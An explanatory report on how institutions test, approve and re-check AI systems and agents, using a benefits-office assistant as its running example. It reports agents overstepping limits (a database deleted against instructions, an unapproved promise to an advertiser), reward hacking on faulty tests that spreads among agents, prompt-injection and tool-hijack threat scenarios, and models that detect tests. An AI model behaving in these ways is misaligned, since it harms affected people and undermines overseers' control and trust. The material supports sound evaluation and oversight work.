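| General skill | Choose which models to try | Error rates on its own applications, overall and by group |
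| A known failure | Add it to the test plan | Whether the failure occurs in its own configuration |

Bad results from tests of the underlying model are more informative about the deployed system than good ones. If an institute finds a model taking unsanctioned actions, the office knows that the model is capable of this and can look for it. If the institute finds nothing, the office learns only that one group of testers found nothing in one setup, possibly with a model that had detected the test.

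The supplier should be able to state the model version, interface, reasoning effort, tools and active safeguards behind every result it quotes. The "evaluation boundary" proposed for independent verification organisations would record many of these details. If the supplier can't provide them, the office should give the score little weight. The office should give no weight to a government test whose results it can't see.

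The office can't learn from outside tests whether caseworkers will notice the assistant's mistakes, or whether it works as well for applicants who write in poor English. But outside results can leave more time to find out. Suppose the office's experts can check 400 of the assistant's answers. If they divide them among six candidate models, each model gets about 67, and finding no serious errors would only suggest that its rate of serious errors is below about 4.5%. If published skill tests let the office rule out four models first, each remaining model gets 200 answers, and finding no serious errors would suggest a rate below 1.5%.

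## What changes when the system is an agent?

The benefits office's assistant only tells caseworkers which documents are missing. If the office also lets it write to applicants, update their files and close applications that stay incomplete, the assistant becomes an agent, a system that acts through tools. Caseworkers can ignore a bad suggestion, but they can't take back a letter the agent has already sent. The office therefore has to check what the agent does to reach a result, including any unrequested side effects.

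*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated workplace where an agent working as a TV programming director had to handle a network broadcast that displaced a local show. The agent updated the listings and told the right colleagues, but it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. It later wrote that no date was confirmed, but by then the advertiser had replied as if the slot were available. A tester who checked only the new schedule would have missed the mistake.

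### Why single-answer tests fall short

Suppose a job takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, the chance of a job without errors is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so nearly one job in five goes wrong somewhere. Over 100 steps, the chance falls to 37%. For 95% of 20-step jobs to be free of errors, the agent would need to be right 99.74% of the time at each step. A test of 300 single steps could hardly tell these two agents apart, because one would make about three errors on average and the other about one.

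Real errors are not independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster with the length of a task than independent errors would predict. But an agent may also notice a mistake and fix it, and if errors are concentrated in a few hard jobs, more of the other jobs finish without any. The office therefore can't calculate the success rate for whole jobs from a test of single steps, and has to run whole jobs several times each.

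An agent's success rate can fall sharply when it has to complete a task every time. Barres and colleagues ran 100 tasks three times with each agent. The best one, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a 68% success rate on a single run. It solved 84% of tasks at least once but only 50% all three times. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 31% all three times (0.68³). The real figure is higher because the agent solves some tasks reliably and repeatedly fails others. The office can look for the kinds of job that its agent gets right every time and approve only those, though three runs are too few to be sure, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time.

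A ranking by single runs can also favour a less reliable agent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by single-run success rate, at 58%, but second by the share of tasks solved all 20 times, at 47%. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time.

Success rates also count every failure the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The paper leaves such violations out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

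### What testers examine instead

#### Permissions

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes an imaginary procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all of the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

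To test the benefits agent for this weakness, a tester can log in with the agent's credentials and try everything it should be unable to do, such as opening staff records or changing an applicant's bank details. If the software blocks an action, it will block it whatever the model decides, so the tester doesn't need to repeat the test hundreds of times. Telling the agent "never change bank details" doesn't give the same assurance.

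#### Conduct in a simulated workplace

An agent can still misuse the actions it is allowed to take. The office can test for this in a copy of its workplace, with invented applicants, a working mailbox and a case system that affects no real people. *CoworkerBench* is an elaborate test of this kind. A language model plays 482 colleagues with their own roles and goals, and the same model grades the agent on 566 checks, 29% of which concern things the agent must not do.

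On average, agents passed 93% of the checks that were hard for technical reasons, but only 61% of those that required discretion or fairness. With more reasoning, agents failed to act when they should have 30% less often, but failed to hold back when they should have only 10% less often. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a simulation of business software, models obeyed every prohibition in 85% to 95% of the 165 tasks that included prohibitions.

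These rates probably exaggerate how often agents fail in ordinary work, because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. They also gave 54 professionals the same workdays, and the average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion, where it did no better. An agent's lapses are also harder to contain than a person's. An agent could make unapproved promises to thousands of applicants overnight, while a caseworker who kept making them would reach far fewer people and could be disciplined.

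#### Handover to a person

Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* has testers push an agent outside the conditions it was built for and check that it hands over to a person. For the benefits agent, they could submit two applications with the same national insurance number, or a letter saying that the applicant has died. The agent should stop and tell the caseworker what it has already done. If it doesn't mention a letter it has sent, the caseworker may send another.

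#### Recovery from errors

An agent's tools can also fail, so Rabanser and colleagues run the same tasks normally and then with deliberate faults, such as timeouts, and compare the success rates. After a timeout, the action may have gone through even though no confirmation arrived, and an agent that simply tries again may do it twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a software wrapper that verifies tool calls. When the task was to activate a customer's account, the success rate of the agent without the wrapper fell from 92% to 64% as faults increased, while the agent with it stayed at 100%. On an invoice task, the agent did almost as well without the wrapper as with it, so the office should test each kind of action separately.

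#### Malicious instructions in documents

A hidden instruction in an uploaded letter could make the original assistant give a caseworker bad advice. The same instruction could make the agent close a rival's application or send someone else's file to the attacker. Testers should plant hidden instructions in every source the agent reads, including emails, scanned documents and tool outputs, then check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

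### A certificate for one version of an agent

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, and the people writing them may overlook a rule. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose generating scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, regulations and measures. The institution first defines the agent's "operational envelope", which consists of the actions it may take, the subjects it may deal with, the safety rules that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and its level of autonomy. An agent that checks for money laundering might be allowed to flag a transaction and file a report, but not to approve a loan.

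Software then generates test cases from the ontology. For each regulation, it writes at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which the agent should catch a violation. If the rule contains a number, such as the $10,000 above which US banks must report cash transactions, the software adds cases just above and just below that number. For each business measure, it writes a calculation the agent should get right, and for each permitted action, it writes an attempt to trick the agent into misusing that action.

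The results go into a signed "trust certificate" for one combination of code, model version and ontology version. An agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios is approved, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's approval, and one below 80% may not go live.

Tuan and Sanyal tested the scenario writing in five settings: financial technology, insurance and health care in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. They chose Vietnam partly because its recent regulations are unlikely to be in most models' training data. A language model wrote 1,800 scenarios under four conditions, each giving it different information. Tuan and Sanyal then compared the scenarios with 125 requirements from the regulations, and used the scenarios to test agents with 25 planted faults.

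| What the model received | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| A grid of user types and scenario types | 33% | 53% |
| Text excerpts from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The structured ontology covered significantly more requirements than the grid, which a commercial product uses, and this held with two other models. Its lead over the other two conditions could be due to chance. In Vietnamese banking, plain excerpts covered more requirements than the ontology, 57% against 49%. The ontology also had the lowest detection rate for planted faults, although the differences in detection were not significant. The content of the regulations may therefore matter more than how it is structured, and an office could get much of the benefit by giving a model the relevant rules as ordinary text.

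There is much less evidence for the certificate than for the scenario writing. The proposal requires scenarios to cover 95% of the applicable requirements, about twice what the best condition achieved. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate required for approval, and nobody has checked whether certified agents cause fewer incidents. The software gate that would block uncertified agents has been designed but not built. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote and judged the scenarios in the main test. One author designed both the ontology and the list of requirements, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

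An incident at a Vietnamese bank, described by Tuan and Sanyal, is a better argument for such tests. During a silent trial, an agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The simulation showed that the problem came from a setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnamese law, the bank, not the supplier, would have been liable for the missed matches.

A pass rate is a poor basis for approval, because an agent that passes 95% of scenarios could still fail the worst ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), avoids this problem by denying a reliability profile to any agent that fails a minimum safety requirement, however well it does on average. Each profile applies to one deployed configuration.

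### Approval for a level of autonomy

AI companies, government institutes and academics who met in Singapore in May 2026 drew up ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, "validated deployment", requires tests and release criteria to match the agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its work. Developers build the test environments, deployers decide how much autonomy to grant, and outside evaluators check the agent in realistic conditions. Deployers also need criteria for updating and withdrawing the agent.

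The five tiers that Hsu and colleagues propose show what this could mean for the benefits office:

| Tier | What the agent may do | Who can stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | List missing documents | The caseworker, who does the work |
| T1 | Draft a letter when a caseworker asks | The caseworker, before sending it |
| T2 | Work through an application, pausing before each important action | The caseworker, who approves each action |
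| T3 | Handle the whole application and ask for help when unsure | The caseworker, if the agent asks |
| T4 | Act without approval inside fixed limits | Software that blocks anything outside the limits |

The step from T2 to T3 is the largest because the office begins to depend on the agent to recognise its own uncertainty. At T2, a caseworker sees every important action and may still catch an agent that is confidently wrong, so good results there are little evidence that the agent can recognise when it is unsure.

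### Why approving one agent does not approve a team

If the office divides the work among several agents, it might assume that a team of approved agents needs no further approval. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same job to one agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The job was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

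No software could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, and teams gave up the goal of treating sepsis more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only one to five points for two weaker models.

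Capable models did not always make worse teams. On a second job, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An institution therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on a different job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to one another. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the models, software from single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis than software from teams. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to four points. The explanation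 worked less well for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification and one programmer served as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it. This closed the gap on the sepsis job for every model, but on the recommender it left Opus 4.6 eight points short. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might respond differently.

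Agents can also learn bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could be honest and either submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer that test required, which the instructions forbade.

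When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

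Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had not labelled the cheat, while 82% cheated when the record listed it as accepted. Agents' behavior also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them.

Agents also cheated when they had no teammates. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Cheating did not always persist, since all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often cheating would start by itself in a benefits office.

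The office can still use the method. Suppose a completeness check passes any file whose documents are all marked as received. A tester could plant a file in which an agent has marked a missing payslip as received, then count how many other agents start doing the same. The office should also appoint one agent or person to check whole applications, with the power to reopen any of them.

### Widening permissions in stages

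The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends starting with narrow access, widening it as evidence accumulates and narrowing it again after failures. The benefits office could start by having the agent draft reminders about missing documents, with a caseworker approving each one. After 300 reminders without a serious error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of serious errors. The office could then let the agent send up to 50 reminders a day without approval, while caseworkers check a random sample. If a fault spoiled every reminder and caseworkers took two days to notice, it would affect at most 100 people.

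The approvals count as evidence only if caseworkers read the letters. Hsu and colleagues would treat a log of reflexive approvals as grounds for rejecting the claimed level of autonomy. The office can plant faulty letters to find out how many its staff catch. A record of 300 good reminders also doesn't show that the agent can safely close applications. A wrongful closure could leave someone without money for rent, so the office should keep requiring a caseworker's approval for closures even after the reminders go out automatically.

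The guidance also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that are not sensitive. Benefit applications include income and health details, so the office would struggle to meet that standard if the agent could read them. The office could come closer by splitting the work between the original assistant and the agent. The assistant would read the applications and tick missing items on a fixed list, but could not send anything. The agent would send the mail, and would receive only the list, a name and an address. An instruction hidden in an uploaded letter might still make the assistant tick the wrong box, but the instruction itself would never reach the agent.

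## How long does a passed check stay valid?

An approval covers one version of the system, in one configuration, for one population and one use. It stays valid until any of those four changes, which could happen within days or not for years. If the benefits office tests and approves its assistant in January, that approval may no longer cover the assistant caseworkers are using in June, even if the office has changed nothing.

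A model can change while keeping its name, as GPT-4o did. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) mentions an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users. A caseworker who asked it to confirm that an application was complete might have got a more agreeable answer that month than the month before.

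Staff can change the configuration with one sentence. If caseworkers complain about long lists and someone adds "keep it short" to the instructions, the assistant may start leaving documents out. As in Yorke's experiment, overall accuracy may hardly change, so the office may not notice.

The population can change without any change to the software. If a local factory closes, the office will get many applications with redundancy letters, which may have been rare in the January test.

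A change of use is the easiest to overlook, because the assistant stays the same. Suppose a manager decides that applications with many missing documents look suspicious and starts sending them to fraud investigators. The assistant still finds missing payslips as well as before, but nobody has tested it as a fraud detector. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex managerial task correctly.

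### When to repeat the check, and how much of it

The office needs two sets of cases. The first, a regression set, is a fixed collection of old cases that the office reruns after every change. It might contain 200 applications, some chosen at random and some because they once caused trouble. The second, a fresh local sample, consists of recent applications chosen at random.

The cases in the regression set never change, so if the results on them get worse by more than the usual variation between runs, the system has changed. If those results hold steady while results on the fresh sample get worse, the applications have probably changed.

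| Trigger | Regression set | Fresh sample | What else to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model or another component | All cases, several runs | Full | Repeat security tests, recheck thresholds and plant errors for staff to find |
| Answers shift with no announced change | All cases, several runs | Small, then full if the shift is real | Ask the supplier what changed |
| Staff edit the instructions, a threshold or a filter | All cases | Small | Recheck any rule that decides which outputs a person reviews |
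| The system gets a new tool, data source or permission | All cases | Small | Repeat integration, access and security tests |
| New kinds of applicant arrive, or a form or rule changes | All cases, after correcting outdated answers | Full, from the affected cases | Compare results by group |
| Someone wants to use the system for another purpose | Little use | Full, from the new task | Repeat the whole check, starting with the intended use |
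| The system makes a serious error, or nearly does | All cases, plus the one that failed | Small, from similar cases | Find out whether staff could have caught it |
| A year passes with no known change | All cases | Small | Rehearse a shutdown and plant errors |

A full sample here is as large as the one in the original test, say 300 cases, and a small one has about 60. If no serious errors are found, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 1% for the full sample and 5% for the small one, so a small sample can't re-establish a 1% limit by itself. A small sample is reasonable after a minor edit because the office also has the January results and the regression set. A hospital that changes the threshold of a sepsis model should use a full sample.

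Repeating every check after every edit would be the most cautious rule, but staff would put off correcting a misleading instruction if it meant 300 expert reviews. The office can save effort by collecting small edits and testing them together once a month.

A regression set can reveal a lot with few cases. Suppose the assistant handled 190 of the 200 correctly before an update and 180 after it, with 12 cases newly wrong and two newly right. If the update had made the assistant neither better nor worse, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. With two separate samples of 200, the same fall from 95% to 90% would be just short of statistically significant. The office can also read the 12 cases to see what went wrong.

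To catch unannounced updates, the office has to rerun the set on a schedule. Innolitics, a consultancy for medical software companies, proposes repeating a performance test every night in case a cloud supplier has changed the model (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). If an update made the assistant fail on another 2% of applications, a set of 200 would have a 98% chance of including at least one such application. If the update affected only one application in 1,000, the chance would be 18%, and running the same 200 cases the next night would hardly raise it.

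### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device in the United States normally has to apply to the FDA again. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for specific future changes when it first applies. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

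The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In an earlier version (2024), the FDA recommended that the methods include acceptance criteria, so the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before the new model exists.

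The 2024 version illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Running on more smartphones with adequate cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving the software to patients |
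| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Catching more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

In the first example, the manufacturer retrains the alarm on more data. The new version has to raise significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity has to stay within an agreed margin of the original device's. If it passes, the manufacturer can release it, update the labelling and tell users. If the retrained model also predicts instability in advance, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan contained no test for it.

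Comparing each update with the original device prevents a gradual decline in sensitivity. Suppose the margin allows a drop of two percentage points, and each of five updates lowers sensitivity by 1.5 points. Every update would pass if the manufacturer compared it with the one before, but sensitivity would fall by 7.5 points in total.

The manufacturer also has to follow the agreed test. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so the change needs a new application. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA could seize.

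Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The study's researchers called this a missed opportunity but did not identify why so few manufacturers use the plans.

A hospital also can't tell from a plan how the new version will perform on its own patients or which alert threshold it will need. It may not hear about the update promptly, either. About three-quarters of the plans described how the manufacturer would notify users. Of those, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions and 30% used direct correspondence.

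The benefits office can write a similar plan for its own changes. The plan might let staff reword reminder letters if the regression set shows no new serious errors, but require a new go/no-go decision before the office lets the assistant close applications.

Such plans fit generative AI less well, because the manufacturer may not control the model inside its product and can't describe changes that another company hasn't decided on yet. In August 2026, the FDA asked for ideas on this in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Covington explains that the FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, whatever model is inside it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to draft guidance on generative AI within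 12 months.

### Should approval depend on understanding the model?

If an approval can lapse overnight because of an update, it might seem better to base it on how the model works inside. Konrad and colleagues disagree. They accept that research into a model's inner workings produces useful evidence, but call it a fallacy to make that evidence the deciding test. In their view, the thing to authorise is a deployment in a particular domain, and it should have six properties:

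- a defined scope
- outputs that someone independent can check
- monitoring after launch
- a named organisation that is accountable
- a way for affected people to get reasons and appeal
- conditions, set in advance, for withdrawing the system

A deployment scores one or zero on each criterion, and its overall score is the lowest of these. If the benefits office had excellent test results and good monitoring but no way for applicants to appeal, its overall score would be zero, whereas an average would hide the missing appeal process.

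They give two main reasons. First, models are good at some tasks and bad at others that look similar, so no general fact about a model can justify every use of it. Second, societies already authorise experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A surgeon, for example, qualifies through exams and supervised practice, answers for mistakes and can lose the right to operate.

Understanding a fault doesn't always mean being able to fix it. In one clinical experiment, there was a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect signs of a hazard inside a model and how well the model's answers dealt with it.

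The comparison with surgeons is weaker for systems that change. A hospital can rely on a surgeon's record because the surgeon is still the same person, whereas a supplier can replace a model overnight. Konrad and colleagues propose monitoring to address this, but they say monitoring is the weak point of medical AI. They cite a review in which only 62 of 692 FDA device documents contained a prospective study of the device after launch. Taken literally, their rule could block most of these devices. This might mean that the rule is too strict or that the devices need more monitoring. The review isn't enough to tell which, since hospitals may monitor devices in ways the FDA's documents don't mention.

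There is a good case for giving more weight to a model's inner workings. A model that recognises tests can behave well until the stakes are real, and clean monitoring results would then be as misleading as clean test results. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* raises this problem and suggests examining a model's internals to check, among other things, whether it reports its knowledge faithfully. This could also expose ordinary faults early, such as the skin-cancer model's reliance on surgeons' ink marks, which tests on similar photographs would keep missing. If the first failure could be catastrophic, monitoring would detect it too late.

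Konrad and colleagues concede that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and object only to requiring it in every case. The disagreement therefore matters most where people can't check the outputs independently. A caseworker can compare the assistant's list with the application, so the benefits office loses little by not understanding the model. Giving an agent control of a power grid without understanding its model would be much riskier.

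A sensible compromise would be to treat signs of deception inside a model as enough reason to stop a high-stakes deployment, but to require more than a clean inspection before approving one. Inspection methods may miss things, and they don't cover local cases, staff or appeals.

### Could monitoring replace the earlier check?

The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" about generative AI devices in return for more monitoring, MedTech Dive reports. Manufacturers might retest a device periodically against its original thresholds, have independent clinicians review samples of its output, and watch for drift.

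Innolitics strongly favours trading studies before launch for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before launch measures one version on one population, months before anyone uses the device, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring also catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells its services to device manufacturers, which would save money under this policy, but its argument about the limits of a single study is sound, since an update can make an expensive study out of date.

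Whether the trade is safe depends on how quickly errors become visible and whether anyone can undo the harm:

| Error | When would someone notice? | Can the harm be undone? | Could monitoring replace the earlier check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder asks for a document the applicant has already sent | Within days | Yes, with an apology | Much of it |
| A misread payslip makes a benefit payment too low | After months, if ever | Partly, since back pay doesn't reverse an eviction | Very little of it |
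| A patient gets the wrong insulin dose | Often within hours | Not always | No |
| Software misses a lung cancer | After about six months | Often not | No |

Suppose the agent sends 200 reminders a day, 5% of them are wrong, and the office stops it after three days because applicants complain. The office then has to correct 30 letters. Now suppose a hospital reads 100 chest X-rays a day, one of which shows cancer, and new software causes staff to miss one in ten cancers they would otherwise have caught. In the English X-ray trial, the median delay before such misses were discovered was 177 days. In that time, the hospital would have missed about 18 cancers.

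Complaints also don't reliably reveal errors, because an applicant who wrongly gets less money may assume the decision was right. The office therefore has to review a random sample of outputs. If the assistant produces 200 outputs a day, 1% contain a serious error and staff check ten a day, they will take ten days on average to find the first error, even if they never overlook one, and by then the assistant will have made about 20.

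Monitoring can't fully replace the earlier check, because it needs a baseline. If reviewers find errors in 4% of outputs, they can't tell whether the system has got worse unless someone measured the rate earlier. In Innolitics' account of the FDA's paper, the assessment before launch serves as this baseline.

The promised monitoring may also never happen, because manufacturers have little incentive to study a device they can already sell. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only 12 of 1,357 AI devices had a registered trial with posted results. El Arab and colleagues found little direct evidence from live monitoring of medical AI. Most of that evidence came from wealthy countries, and much of it from radiology. They also found that institutions could act on monitoring more easily when they had already linked it to ways of correcting problems.

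A regulator or institution that accepts a lighter check could protect itself by giving the approval an end date. The benefits office might approve its reminder agent for six months and name a manager who must stop it if serious errors exceed 1%. If nobody has produced the monitoring results by then, the approval lapses and caseworkers go back to sending the reminders themselves.
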